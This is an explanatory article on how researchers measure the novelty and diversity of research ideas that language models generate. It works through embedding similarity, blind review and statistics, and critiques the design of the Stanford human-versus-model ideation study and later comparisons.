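# Measuring the novelty and diversity of research ideas generated by language models

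## What novelty and diversity mean for a research idea

In this field, a research idea is a written proposal for a study, with a problem, a motivation, a method and a plan of experiments. Ideation is the stage that produces these proposals, and execution is everything after that, up to a finished study with results. Large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, can now generate thousands of research ideas. Since 2024, a small field has developed to study how original those ideas are.

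The meaning of novelty and diversity matters in practice because ideation is the first step in the automated research pipelines that several groups are building. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) point out in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* that the quality of the ideas can limit what such a pipeline produces. Scientists also use models directly, and OpenAI lists generating hypotheses among their uses of ChatGPT. In the best-known result, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) of Stanford University found in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* that experts rated a model's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. How to interpret this result depends largely on what "novel" means.

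### How a language model produces an idea

The simplest way to get a research idea from a language model is to ask for one in a prompt, the text given to the model. For example, the prompt could be "propose a new way to stop language models from inventing facts." Sending the same prompt twice usually produces two different texts, because the software picks each next word partly at random from those the model rates as likely. Researchers call this sampling, and most ideation systems rely heavily on it.

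The 2024 Stanford system is deliberately simple, so it shows the usual parts well. Given a topic, the model first writes queries for Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, then collects up to 120 papers and scores them for relevance and interest. The prompt for generating ideas contains a few worked examples and the titles of earlier ideas, which the model is asked not to repeat. Half of the time, it also contains the titles and abstracts of ten of the best retrieved papers. Si and colleagues used these prompts to generate 4,000 short "seed" ideas per topic, because they expected only a small fraction to be good.

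Software then removed near-duplicates, leaving about 5 percent of the seed ideas, and the model expanded these into full proposals. To rank the proposals, the model compared them in pairs, and the one it judged better got a point. After five rounds, the proposals with the most points went forward. The team used pairs because models predicted review scores poorly when asked for a number, but the model they chose could identify the accepted paper in a pair of conference submissions, one accepted and one rejected, 71.4 percent of the time.

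Newer systems divide the work into more specialised roles. *IdeaScientist* (2026) describes a system with separate roles for finding a gap in earlier work, devising a solution and writing the report. The developers trained each role for its own task. The system looks for mechanisms that solved a similar problem in another field. Like earlier systems, it uses retrieval, now from a store of 2.77 million research ideas.

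Human raters see only the few ideas that the ranking step puts at the top, so we can learn very little from their scores about the thousands of drafts ranked lower.

### Novel to a reader, novel in the literature, good in practice

*Judged novelty* is the novelty score that raters give an idea after reading it. Reviewers in the Stanford study rated whether an idea was "creative and different from existing works on the topic" and brought fresh insights, on a scale from 1 (many existing ideas are the same) to 10 (very different from all existing ideas, in an interesting and clever way). The important threshold was between 5 and 6, where the differences from earlier work become large enough to support a new paper. Reviewers were encouraged to search for related work, but the average review took 32 minutes. A judged novelty score therefore depends on both the idea and what one reader knows or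 can find in about half an hour.

An idea has *literature novelty* if it is absent from earlier published work. Nobody can determine this from the proposal alone. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, told experts to assume plagiarism and look for the source. On their scale, which runs in the opposite direction to the Stanford one, 5 means that the method matches one or two earlier papers point for point, and 1 means that the proposal is completely original. One matching paper is enough to show that an idea is old, but a search that finds none doesn't prove that the idea is new, because it may have missed a match.

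Novelty also depends on which literature an idea is compared with. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) scores ideas for "local" novelty against the eight papers in the prompt, and for "global" novelty against further papers from a web search. An idea can easily be absent from those eight papers but already known in the field.

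The *value of an idea once executed* is how much it proves to be worth when someone carries it out. Measuring this takes a lot of work. In their 2025 study, Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers to carry out one idea each, spending an average of 103 hours per project, before other experts reviewed the results.

*Feasibility* is how readily someone could carry out the idea with the time, data and money available. It is a separate measure, and a feasible project may still be worthless. The 2024 review form defined those resources as one to two months of a typical computer science PhD student's time, with plenty of paid access to commercial models but few computers of their own. The same proposal could score differently for a large industrial laboratory.

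An invented example shows how much these can differ. A proposal called Echo Check aims to catch a model inventing facts. The software translates the user's question into Finnish and back, asks the model both versions, and withholds the answer if the two replies disagree. Three reviewers have never seen anything like it and give it an 8 for novelty. They give it a 9 for feasibility because it needs only a few days and a small budget.

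Suppose someone finds a workshop paper from four years earlier that describes exactly this procedure under another name. Judged novelty is still 8, because that is the score the reviewers gave, but the proposal now gets a 5, the worst possible score, on Gupta and Pruthi's scale. Suppose also that a student runs the experiment. The model makes the same mistakes in both versions of the question, so the check catches almost nothing and the finished study is a failure.

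One of these facts can change without the others changing. If the workshop paper did not exist, Echo Check would be new to the literature, but it would still be useless. A better experimental result would make it useful, although the idea would still be someone else's.

### Diversity belongs to a set

*Diversity* is how much the ideas in a set differ from one another, so it can't be measured for a single idea.

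A set of ideas can be novel without being diverse. If the workshop paper did not exist, Echo Check would be an original idea. If a model then generated it ten times, each copy would be novel compared with earlier published work. Ten reviewers who each saw one copy might all score it 8, for an average of 8, even though the person who asked for ten ideas had received only one. Ten textbook methods from different areas of a field would be a diverse set, but none of them would be novel.

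Averaging the scores of individual ideas cannot show how diverse they are as a set, which is why diversity went largely unmeasured for a while. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) point out in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* that each research idea from a source may look novel, feasible and coherent while the source's output as a whole stays narrow. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Ulrich (2026) reports a parallel case in product design, using ideas for products that college students might buy for under 50 dollars. The model ideas scored higher than the human ones on average for willingness to buy and were seven times as likely to rank in the top tenth, but they were less novel individually and less diverse as a set. The novelty result differs from Stanford's, which came from a different domain, so findings about one kind of idea may not hold for another.

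### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Anyone can spot ten exact copies of an idea, but researchers need a computer to measure how similar the ideas are in 4,000 differently worded drafts. They use a model to turn each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts with similar meanings get embeddings that are close together. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

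Say that three ideas have the embeddings A = (3, 4), B = (4, 3) and C = (4, −3). Each is an arrow on a sheet of graph paper, starting at the origin. *Cosine similarity* measures how nearly two arrows point the same way:

cosine similarity = (sum of the products of matching numbers) ÷ (length of one arrow × length of the other)

All three arrows have length 5, since 3² + 4² = 5². For A and B, the sum is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, and dividing by 5×5 = 25 gives a similarity of 0.96, so they are nearly the same idea. For A and C, the sum is 3×4 − 4×3 = 0, so they have nothing in common on this measure. The similarity of B and C is 7 ÷ 25 = 0.28. Doubling an arrow's length doesn't change its similarity to the others, because similarity depends only on direction.

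Wang and colleagues measure the diversity of a set by subtracting each pair's similarity from 1 to get a distance, then averaging the distances over all pairs. For A, B and C the distances are 0.04, 1 and 0.72, so the diversity is about 0.59. Ten copies of Echo Check form 45 pairs, all at distance 0, so their diversity is 0.

The Stanford team published a few of their model's ideas for getting language models to state their confidence correctly, each with the most similar other idea in the pool. "Fractal Uncertainty Decomposition" and "Semantic Fractal Decomposition", which both break a question into ever smaller parts and collect a confidence estimate at each level, have a similarity of 0.81. "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting" and "Quantum Superposition Prompting" have a similarity of 0.77. "Adaptive Precision Boundary Probing" and "Contextual Confidence Oscillation", which do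 look like different methods, have a similarity of 0.70. The team set the threshold for duplicates at 0.8 after inspecting examples by hand, so the fractal pair counts as one idea and the quantum pair as two, though many readers would call the quantum pair one idea as well. The scale is also compressed, since a gap of only 0.11 separates the fractal pair from a pair that looks quite distinct.

Embeddings also capture how similar texts are, which is close to, but not the same as, how similar their ideas are. Two proposals can share a subject and vocabulary but differ in the one step that matters. Chen and colleagues instead sort ideas by the kind of gap they address and the kind of method they propose, then look at how evenly the ideas are spread across the categories.

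Whatever the measure, the result depends on which ideas are grouped into a set. Wang and colleagues compared ideas that models wrote after reading eight papers with ideas written from the topic alone. Within groups of five ideas from the same eight papers, reading lowered diversity by 5.6 to 17.9 percent, depending on how the software had picked the papers. But when the researchers pooled all 50 ideas per model and topic, across different selections of papers, reading raised diversity by 10.2 to 18.1 percent for four of the five ways of picking papers.

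### Homogenization

*Homogenization* is a loss of diversity, and it can happen in several ways. One model may generate the same ideas repeatedly, as in the Echo Check case. Different models may generate similar ideas, so that a laboratory that switches to another company's model gets the same proposals again. Or the people who use the models may converge. If ten researchers with different projects in mind consult the same chatbot, each may end up with a slightly better project that is more like everyone else's. The field then loses diversity even though each researcher benefits, and none of them could notice the loss from their own project alone.

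The Stanford team raised this last possibility as a concern about wide adoption but did not test it. Some evidence comes from creative work outside research. PsyPost reports an analysis in which people's output stayed more uniform on new tasks after they had worked with a generative model, though the researchers call that evidence preliminary.

### Baseline, blind review and p-value

Saying that there is a loss, or that something is "more novel", implies a comparison, and three terms from the design of experiments come up whenever researchers make one.

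A *baseline* is what a result is compared with, and a weak one makes the result look better than it is. The Stanford comparison used ideas by human experts as its baseline, and the experiment by Wang and colleagues used ideas that models wrote without being given any papers.

In a *blind review*, the raters do not know where each idea came from. This keeps raters who expect machine ideas to be stale or brilliant from letting that expectation affect their scores. Hiding the author's name only works if raters cannot identify the author from the writing style.

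A *p-value* is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if chance alone were at work. Suppose a rater ranks three model ideas and three human ideas, and the model ideas take the top three places. There are 20 ways to pick three ideas out of six, and only one is the top three. If the source made no difference, this result would therefore occur one time in 20, a p-value of 0.05. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. A p-value does not measure the size of the difference, and with enough reviews, a gap of a tenth of a point on a ten-point scale can be statistically significant.

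## Setting up a fair comparison between human and model ideas

A low p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation for a gap between two groups of scores, but the gap may still come from something other than who had the ideas. The model's proposals might be longer, for example, or the human writers might have picked duller topics. Researchers call such factors confounders. The 2024 study by Si and colleagues is the best example of how to deal with them. It took about a year and involved 104 researchers as writers, reviewers or both. The team controlled the subject, format and style of the proposals before anyone scored them. Most of these decisions made the comparison fairer but also narrowed what it can show.

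### Scope and topics

The study covers only prompting research, which looks for better ways to word and structure the instructions given to a language model. The team chose this area because they wanted other researchers to carry out the ideas later, and prompting projects need very little computing hardware. Prompting research also produced chain-of-thought prompting, which greatly improved what models could do by having them write out intermediate steps before answering.

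However, a prompting idea is also easy to invent. A model can probably turn almost any analogy into a series of prompts that looks coherent on paper, which would be much harder in a field where a proposal has to respect the limits of a laboratory. Si and colleagues expect their protocol to carry over to other fields but warn that the conclusions may not.

Within prompting research, the team took seven topics from the calls for papers of recent conferences: bias, coding, safety, multilingual tasks, factuality, mathematics and uncertainty. Each human writer chose one, and the system produced an idea on the same topic. Every condition therefore has the same number of ideas on each topic, ranging from 11 on factuality, 10 on multilingual tasks and 9 on coding down to 4 each on bias and mathematics. If the topics had not been matched, a model might have favoured safe subjects that reviewers find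 boring, and the scores would have reflected taste in topics.

This matching is sensible, but it mostly removes the choice of what to work on, which is part of having a research idea. It is also coarse, since two proposals about factuality can address quite different problems. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) uses a tighter match, in which reviewers rank proposals written for the same research question. This leaves only the approach to compare, so it suits a study of methods better than a study of ideation as a whole.

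### One template and one style

Both the writers and the model had to fill in a template based on grant applications. It has fields for the title, problem statement, motivation, proposed method, step-by-step experiment plan, test cases and fallback plan. Both also received the same example, which the team had written up from a published paper. In that paper's method, a model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers them and then revises the draft.

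Without a template, one person might submit three lines and another a complete plan, and reviewers would partly be scoring effort. The test cases are especially useful because the writer has to show an input on which the existing method fails and one on which the new method succeeds, with the expected outputs, which makes a vague idea harder to hide.

But the same requirement excludes theoretical work. For example, a proposal to prove that no prompt can remove a certain kind of error has no test case on which a new method succeeds. The team also excluded position papers, surveys and analyses because it considered judgements of them too subjective. The results therefore cover only ideas for new methods testable by experiment, a much narrower category than "research ideas". The shared example may also have pushed both the human and model ideas towards multi-step prompting methods, but the study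 has no condition without the example to check this.

Even when two proposals follow the same template, the prose can reveal whether a person or a model wrote them. People may write in a more informal and engaging way. The team therefore had a language model rewrite every proposal in one style, which is called style normalization. The model was allowed to change only wording and formatting, and had to keep the exact meaning, all the sections and the names of all methods and datasets. The one deliberate exception was that it replaced any version of Claude or Llama mentioned in a proposal with the latest one. Because rewriting can easily damage an idea, the first author checked by hand that each human proposal still had all its content.

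In a small test after rewriting, expert judges told the AI ideas from the human ones with 50 percent accuracy, no better than guessing. That is encouraging, but a small test can miss a real ability to tell them apart. For example, if the judges made only 20 guesses, judges who could identify the source 65 percent of the time would still get ten or fewer right in about one in eight such tests.

Rewriting also can't remove clues that are part of the idea. The instructions protected the names of methods, so a name like "Fractal Uncertainty Decomposition" would reach the reviewers unchanged. A reviewer who has noticed that models often use metaphors from physics could take that as a sign of the source. Reviewers have probably had more practice at recognizing AI-written ideas since 2024. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), four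 human reviewers correctly identified 79 percent of the AI-written proposals and 72 percent of the human ones. The strongest language models were nearly perfect at the same task. A study that uses language-model judges therefore can't assume that those judges are blind to the source just because human readers are.

Even with the template and the rewriting, the AI proposals were almost a third longer than the human ones, averaging 1,186 words compared with 902. The extra detail may have made reviewers think the AI proposals were more carefully thought out, or it may have given them more to criticise, and the design can't separate these effects. The rewriting step could not have solved this, because it wasn't allowed to add or remove details. A length limit from the start would have been simpler, as in the physics study, where people and models all wrote one-page plans. However, a single page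 may not hold the experimental detail that a reviewer needs to judge whether the idea would work.

### From 28,000 drafts to 49 ideas

The reviewers rated three sets of 49 ideas: ideas by human experts, ideas the system generated and ranked itself, and ideas the system generated but a researcher selected. The system used the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in June 2024. That model is now more than two years old and many generations behind, so the scores are evidence only about it and the software around it.

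The system worked as follows on each topic:

1. The model collected its 120 or fewer papers by searching for keywords, looking up particular papers or following their references, and chose each search in light of what the earlier ones had returned. When it scored the papers, it favoured those that contained computational experiments.
2. The 4,000 seed ideas were short so that the model could try more of them within the same amount of text. When the prompt included papers, the software drew them at random from the top 20 to make the ideas more varied.
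3. Once the software had removed near-duplicates, the model expanded the remaining seeds and compared each proposal with the ten most relevant papers it could find. It dropped a proposal if any of the papers seemed equivalent, if the work needed too much labour or hardware, or if the plan contradicted itself. This step removed only about 1 percent.
4. The five rounds of ranking followed a tournament format used in chess, in which each proposal meets others with similar scores.

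To choose the number of rounds, the team ran the tournament on 1,200 papers about language models submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and compared the ranking with the papers' existing scores from human reviewers. After one round, the ten papers that the model ranked highest had an average human score 0.56 points above that of the ten it ranked lowest. The gap was 1.73 after five rounds and 1.30 after six. The team chose five because it gave the largest gap. The drop at six suggests that luck accounted for part of that gap, so the ranking is probably somewhat less accurate than the 1.73 figure implies.

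Seven topics with 4,000 seeds each make 28,000 drafts. Removing duplicates left roughly 1,400, and reviewers saw 49 of those, or about 3.5 percent. There are good reasons to select this way. Anyone using such a system would read only the top of the list rather than thousands of drafts, and people also discard most of their ideas before writing one down.

But the ratings apply only to the ideas that this system ranked highest, so they don't show how novel a typical idea from Claude 3.5 Sonnet was. The team had also picked the ranking model because it was the best of those tested at predicting which papers a conference would accept. The AI ideas had therefore been filtered by reviewers' preferences before the study's own reviewers read them, while the human ideas had been filtered only by their writers' judgement. The study didn't include a fourth set drawn at random from the 1,400 proposals,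 which would have shown how much of the result came from the ranking.

In the third condition, the first author picked 49 of the generated proposals by hand to estimate how good the AI ideas could look with a better ranker. According to the paper's text, only 17 of the 49 were also in the automatically ranked set, although the topic-by-topic counts in its appendix add up to 18.

This condition is useful for judging the ranker, but it measures a model together with an expert who chooses among its ideas. No expert picked the best of several drafts for the human writers. The first author, who made the choices, had also expected before the experiment that the AI ideas would beat the human ones, while his two co-authors had expected no difference. The team disclosed this, and it doesn't show that he chose unfairly, but it would have been better to have a researcher without a stake in the result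 choose the ideas.

The two AI conditions also aren't independent, because they share about a third of their ideas and, apparently, the reviews of those ideas. The three conditions have 119, 109 and 109 reviews, a total of 337, but the reviewers wrote only 298. Good scores in both AI conditions are therefore weaker evidence than two independent results would be.

### Who wrote the human ideas

The human ideas came from people who answered advertisements in a Slack channel with 1,426 language-technology researchers, on social media and at a conference. Participants had to be in the United States and to have published at least one paper at a major AI venue. The 49 writers came from 26 institutions, and 11 of the writers were from Stanford itself. They had published 12 papers on average. Thirty-six were PhD students, nine were master's students and only one was a postdoctoral researcher.

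The "experts" here are mostly PhD students with some publications. They are a reasonable baseline because such students do much of the work on projects like this. The comparison doesn't show how the AI ideas would do against those of senior researchers who have spent decades choosing problems.

Each writer had ten days to submit one idea and received $300, with a $1,000 bonus for each of the five ideas that reviewers scored highest. Writers agreed not to use AI tools and reported spending 2 to 15 hours on the task, with an average of 5.5. The team collected 50 ideas and discarded one because it was essentially a paraphrase of an existing abstract. A person made that check, while in the automatically ranked condition the model checked its own proposals against earlier papers.

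The payment and bonus gave people a reason to take the task seriously, and 5.5 hours is a substantial effort. But in a survey after the study, 37 of the 49 writers said they had thought of their idea on the spot. On average, the writers placed the idea at about the top 43 percent of their own past ideas. Si and colleagues conclude that they probably collected median-level ideas. The writers were asked to compare the idea only with ones they had worked on, which had already seemed worth pursuing. The rankings are also the writers' own estimates, and people may not be good at ranking their past work.

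The writers may also have held back their best ideas. A researcher with an excellent idea can turn it into a paper, which is worth more to a PhD student than $300 and a small chance of a bonus. It would be odd to give such an idea to strangers, particularly when the team planned to have other people carry out the ideas.

The study compares the top few percent of the system's distinct proposals with fairly ordinary ideas that people produced in less than a working day, so both the selection and the human baseline favor the system. This is probably the largest imbalance in the design. It limits the result to a comparison of a system's selected output with an expert's typical work under time pressure, though it doesn't make the result wrong. Asking each writer for several ideas and having the writer or a colleague pick the best would make the two sides more comparable, but it would cost much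 more.

Published papers are another possible baseline, and Chen and colleagues use them as the human reference in *Measuring the Gap*. Si and colleagues also planned such a comparison. In July 2024, they used their system to generate ideas on 23 topics from the call for papers of EMNLP, a language-technology conference. They stored the ideas and registered their analysis plan before the accepted papers came out in October, so the system could not have copied from those papers. Accepted papers are much closer to people's best work. But they are also finished studies, revised in light of results, so comparing them with untested proposals gives the human ideas an unfair advantage.

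### Comparisons with newer models

The three later blind comparisons described here use newer models, but they also change the design, so none is a simple update of the Stanford result. The physics study is small, with 32 proposals for eight projects. Experts conceived the projects, and then human researchers and mid-2025 versions of ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each wrote a plan for every project. Giving both sides the same projects matches them very closely, but the study mostly tests planning because a person had already supplied the main idea.

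To control what each system could read, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Ideation Arena*, gave every system the titles and abstracts of the works cited in a published paper and forbade further searching. In the Stanford study, the model's own searches determined what it read, so a good idea could have come from a lucky search. The *Ideation Arena* reviewers, 105 computer scientists, made more than 6,000 blind comparisons between pairs of proposals. The 14 models include GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Opus, which are much newer than the Stanford model. However, the comparisons included no human-written ideas, so the votes can rank the systems against one another but can't show whether any of them matches a researcher.

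*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest later comparison of human and model work. Eleven reviewers assessed 96 proposals by six models from 2025 and 2026, alongside 96 papers from 2026, and each document received two reviews. The documents came from four areas of computer science, including code generation and automated research. The models could search only literature published by the end of 2025. Several of the models are light and inexpensive, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the results may understate what the strongest systems can do.

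The team wanted to know whether ideas that no human paper shares are missed opportunities or just weak, so it sampled equal numbers of proposals that do and don't overlap with a 2026 paper, as judged by a language model. Few proposals closely match a human paper, so this sample isn't typical of the models' output. The team didn't select proposals for quality, which removes the advantage that ranking gave the AI side in the Stanford study.

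The human baseline in *IdeaTaste* is much stronger than a commissioned idea because the papers are finished work that their authors chose to release, although many are preprints that no conference or journal has reviewed. The papers may not be purely human, since Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that some authors wrote with help from models. On average, the AI proposals scored lower than the papers on every measure of quality. The Stanford study compared selected AI ideas with ordinary human ones, while *IdeaTaste* compares unselected AI ideas with finished human papers. In both studies, the side with the more favourable selection did better on the main result. The models, fields and rating scales also differ, so selection can't be the whole explanation, but the pattern is a good reason to check how each side's ideas were chosen before comparing their scores.

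The blinding was also weaker. Reviewers saw each document's title and abstract, along with a summary that a model had extracted in a fixed format. They labelled the AI proposals as AI-generated in 86 percent of reviews and the human papers as AI-generated in 39 percent. The summaries left out results, but a paper's abstract normally reports whether the method worked, so reviewers who estimated a human paper's chance of success may already have known the outcome.

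The most important difference for assessing novelty is the review form. The *IdeaTaste* reviewers rated soundness, presentation, contribution, feasibility and expected success, and gave an overall rating. They did not score novelty separately, so their ratings cannot confirm or overturn the Stanford finding that the AI ideas seemed more novel.

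## Collecting and analysing expert ratings

The Stanford reviewers scored novelty separately, on a ten-point scale. The human ideas averaged 4.84, the AI ideas 5.64, and the AI ideas that a researcher had picked by hand 5.81. The conclusions these scores can support depend on who the reviewers were, how the team analysed the scores and how well the reviewers agreed.

### The reviewers and the review form

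Si and colleagues recruited 79 reviewers from 32 institutions, mostly PhD students and postdoctoral researchers. All had published at least two papers, and 72 had reviewed for a major AI conference or journal. Each reviewer named two preferred topics and received two to seven proposals on them, including at least one human idea and one AI idea. The team assigned the proposals at random, except that nobody reviewed an idea from their own institution. Each idea received two to four reviews, and the team paid reviewers $25 per review.

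Of the 79 reviewers, 24 had also written an idea for the study. The best-rated human ideas earned a bonus, so these reviewers had a small incentive to give other human ideas low scores. They could act on it only if they could tell which proposals were human, which the blinding was meant to hide.

The form asked reviewers to score each idea's novelty, excitement, feasibility, expected effectiveness and overall quality, and to give a written reason for each score. Having to give reasons makes careless scoring harder. In 80 of the 298 reviews, the reviewer linked to an existing paper to argue that the method was not novel. The other 218 are harder to interpret, because a reviewer who gave no link may have searched and found nothing, or may not have searched.

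### Three ways to analyse the same scores

The simplest analysis treats each review as a separate data point and gives the AI ideas a 0.80-point lead on novelty (p < 0.01).

That p-value is calculated as if the reviews were independent, but they aren't. Suppose the invented Echo Check proposal was one of the AI ideas, and four reviewers gave it an 8. The analysis would count this as four pieces of evidence that AI ideas are novel, although all four scores are for the same idea. Treating related scores as independent usually makes a p-value too small.

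The team therefore also averaged each idea's reviews and compared the two sets of 49 averages. The lead shrank slightly, to 0.76 (p = 0.03).

Averaging by idea doesn't correct for harsh and lenient reviewers, though. If lenient reviewers received more AI ideas, those ideas would look better than they are. So for each reviewer who had scored both kinds of idea, the team also subtracted the reviewer's average score for human ideas from their average for AI ideas. A harsh reviewer who gives human ideas a 3 and AI ideas a 4 then counts the same as a generous one who gives them a 7 and an 8. Across 70 reviewers, AI ideas scored an average of 0.94 points higher for novelty.

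The analysis by reviewer also has a weakness, because several reviewers may have read the same unusual idea. Mixed-effects models can estimate the effects of idea and reviewer together. Si and colleagues also fitted such models and report that the results support their conclusions.

Testing many scores at once will also probably produce a few significant differences by chance. The team used the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons, so each difference needs stronger evidence to count as significant.

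The table gives the averages over reviews and lists the analyses in which each AI set scored significantly higher than the human ideas.

| Score | Human ideas | AI ideas | AI ideas significantly higher | Hand-picked AI ideas | Hand-picked ideas significantly higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | all three | 5.81 | all three |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | by review, by reviewer | 5.46 | all three |
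| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | none | 6.44 | none |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | none | 5.55 | none |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | none | 5.34 | by review, by reviewer |

Only the lead in novelty holds in all three analyses for both AI sets. The lead in excitement holds in all three only for the ideas hand-picked with an expert's help. All three analyses use the same reviews, so they don't count as separate replications. Their agreement makes it unlikely that the result comes from how the team counted the scores, but a bias in the scores themselves would affect all three.

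AI ideas scored moderately higher on novelty than human ideas. Scores varied a lot within each set, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of about 1.8 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen review of an AI idea would have a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen review of a human idea about 62 percent of the time. But the gap is important because the median score was 5 for human ideas and 6 for AI ideas, and the threshold for a new paper on the review form lies between those scores.

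### Feasibility and the overall score

Si and colleagues write in their abstract that reviewers judged the AI ideas "slightly weaker on feasibility". On average, the AI ideas scored 0.27 points lower than the human ideas, and the hand-picked AI ideas scored 0.17 points lower. Neither difference was significant in any of the three analyses, so saying that AI ideas are less feasible would overstate the finding.

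This doesn't show that the ideas were equally feasible either. Based on the published standard errors, the true average feasibility score for the AI ideas could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8 points lower to 0.2 points higher. The team acknowledges that the study was too small to settle the question.

The written comments give some reason to suspect a real difference. Reviewers complained that AI proposals were vague about how to carry out key steps, chose datasets that didn't fit the question, or left out obvious methods to compare against. One proposal required retraining a model with 176 billion parameters, although the prompt had told the system to consider feasibility. Reviewers more often described the human ideas as close to existing work but likely to succeed. But these examples don't show how common each fault was.

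Feasibility may also matter more in laboratory and clinical fields. In *AI-Assisted Hypothesis Generation to Address Challenges in Cardiotoxicity Research*, experts assessed GPT-4o's hypotheses about treatments that damage the heart and considered many of its experimental designs too ambitious or lacking in practical detail.

Feasibility had almost no bearing on the overall score in the Stanford study. The overall score had a correlation of 0.85 with excitement, 0.73 with novelty and 0.64 with expected effectiveness, but only 0.10 with feasibility, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. Feasibility scores varied about as much as the others, so a lack of variation doesn't explain the low correlation. Reviewers seem to have based the overall score mainly on novelty and excitement. Anyone who uses such scores to choose projects should therefore assess feasibility separately.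 A system that learns to raise the overall score would also gain almost nothing by making its ideas more practical.

Given the correlation, we would expect the AI ideas' lead of 0.80 in novelty to come with a lead of about 0.6 in overall score, but the actual lead was only 0.17. Reviewers may have marked the AI ideas down for the faults they described in their comments. The margin of error is wide, so the shortfall could also be due to chance.

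### What low agreement does to the result

Si and colleagues measured agreement by randomly splitting the reviewers of each idea into two halves. They used one half's scores to pick the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, then checked how often the other half's scores put those ideas on the same side. Over 20 random splits, the two halves agreed 56.1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The same measure gives 66.0 percent for a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 71.9 percent for ICLR submissions about language models in 2024.

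This is probably partly because conference reviewers can see a study's results, while the Stanford reviewers had to guess them. The small number of reviews also matters, because splitting an idea's two to four reviewers in half leaves only one or two people in each group.

The novelty scores have the same problem, in that reviewers could barely separate the more novel ideas in a set from the less novel ones. Single reviews of human ideas had a standard deviation of 1.79. If the scores depended only on the reviewer, averaging the roughly 2.4 reviews per idea would reduce this to about 1.15. The actual figure was only slightly higher, at 1.26. The average scores of the AI ideas varied somewhat more (1.39, where chance alone would give about 1.18), and those of the hand-picked ideas varied no more than chance would produce (1.07, against an expected 1.11).

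Even scores this noisy can show a difference between two sets of ideas. Suppose that each review is the idea's true novelty plus a random error of a couple of points. A single review is then nearly useless, but the errors are about as often too high as too low, so they mostly cancel out when many reviews are averaged. The 119 reviews of human ideas have a standard deviation of 1.79, so the uncertainty in their average (its standard error) is only about 0.16 points. Such errors make a real difference harder to detect, and the p-values already account for them, so low agreement is a poor reason to dismiss the difference in averages.

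Averaging ratings can't remove an error that most reviewers share. If reviewers tend to mistake detail for originality, they will favour the more detailed set of ideas, and collecting more reviews would only make the biased estimate more precise. A high agreement rate would not rule this out, because a shared bias makes reviewers agree more.

Length is one possible source of such a bias, since the Stanford AI proposals were longer than the human ones. In *Ideation Arena*, Chen and colleagues had experts choose between pairs of AI proposals. When the two systems were of similar strength, experts preferred the longer proposal in 52.8 to 58.7 percent of comparisons, depending on the criterion. The ranking of the systems stayed broadly similar after the team adjusted for length. Longer proposals may also contain better ideas, so the preference isn't necessarily a mistake. A preference of this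 size could explain part of the AI proposals' lead in novelty in the Stanford study, though probably not all of it.

Low agreement among reviewers weakens claims about individual ideas much more. A team that picks the ten highest-scoring proposals out of 49 will have picked partly by luck, and it should expect their scores to fall when new reviewers read them. More reviews per idea would help, but they wouldn't correct a misjudgement that reviewers share about what will work. Testing for that requires carrying out the ideas. Si and colleagues found in 2025 that ratings fell more for AI ideas than for human ones after the ideas were carried out.

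### Ophthalmology and physics

Studies in other fields have usually had far fewer people writing the human ideas. *Can large language models help young researchers develop new clinical research ideas?* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a short Comment in *The Lancet Digital Health*, reports an experiment in ophthalmology. The experiment compared three researchers working alone, three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2), and researchers who first wrote their own ideas and then improved them with a model of their choice.

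Each group proposed 35 ideas on common eye conditions, some from a topic, some after reading a published paper, and some through a group discussion. Fifteen ophthalmology experts, who did not know the sources, scored each idea out of 10 overall and out of 5 for novelty, feasibility and four other qualities. When the experts guessed each idea's source, they did little better than chance (a kappa of 0.09, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

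Overall, researchers without models averaged 5.7, models alone 5.9 and researchers with models 6.7. The difference between researchers without models and models alone was not significant (p = 0.951), but researchers with models scored significantly higher than those without (p < 0.0001). In the two tasks that people did individually, those who used a model scored 1.7 points higher in one and 0.8 higher in the other. In the group discussion, researchers with and without models both averaged 6.6.

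The tiny p-value overstates the strength of the evidence, because each group depended on only three people or three models. If one of the three researchers was unusually weak, dozens of expert ratings would measure that weakness precisely but would not show how researchers perform in general. This is the same problem as counting four reviews of Echo Check as four ideas. The design also lacks a control group of researchers who had the same time to revise their ideas without a model, so some of the gain may come from taking a second look.

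Yang and colleagues also point out that the idea with the highest novelty score came from the researchers who used models, and the one with the highest feasibility score from those who didn't. One top idea out of 35 is weak evidence about a group, particularly when individual scores are so noisy.

In *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs*, Gu and Krenn (2026) collected ratings from 110 research group leaders at the Max Planck Society, a large German research organisation. These raters were much more senior than the Stanford reviewers. The typical leader had published 36 papers, compared with 13 for the typical reviewer. The ideas came from SciMuse, a system Gu and Krenn built that proposes a joint project for two researchers based on their recent papers, often with the help of a map of scientific concepts drawn from 58 million articles.

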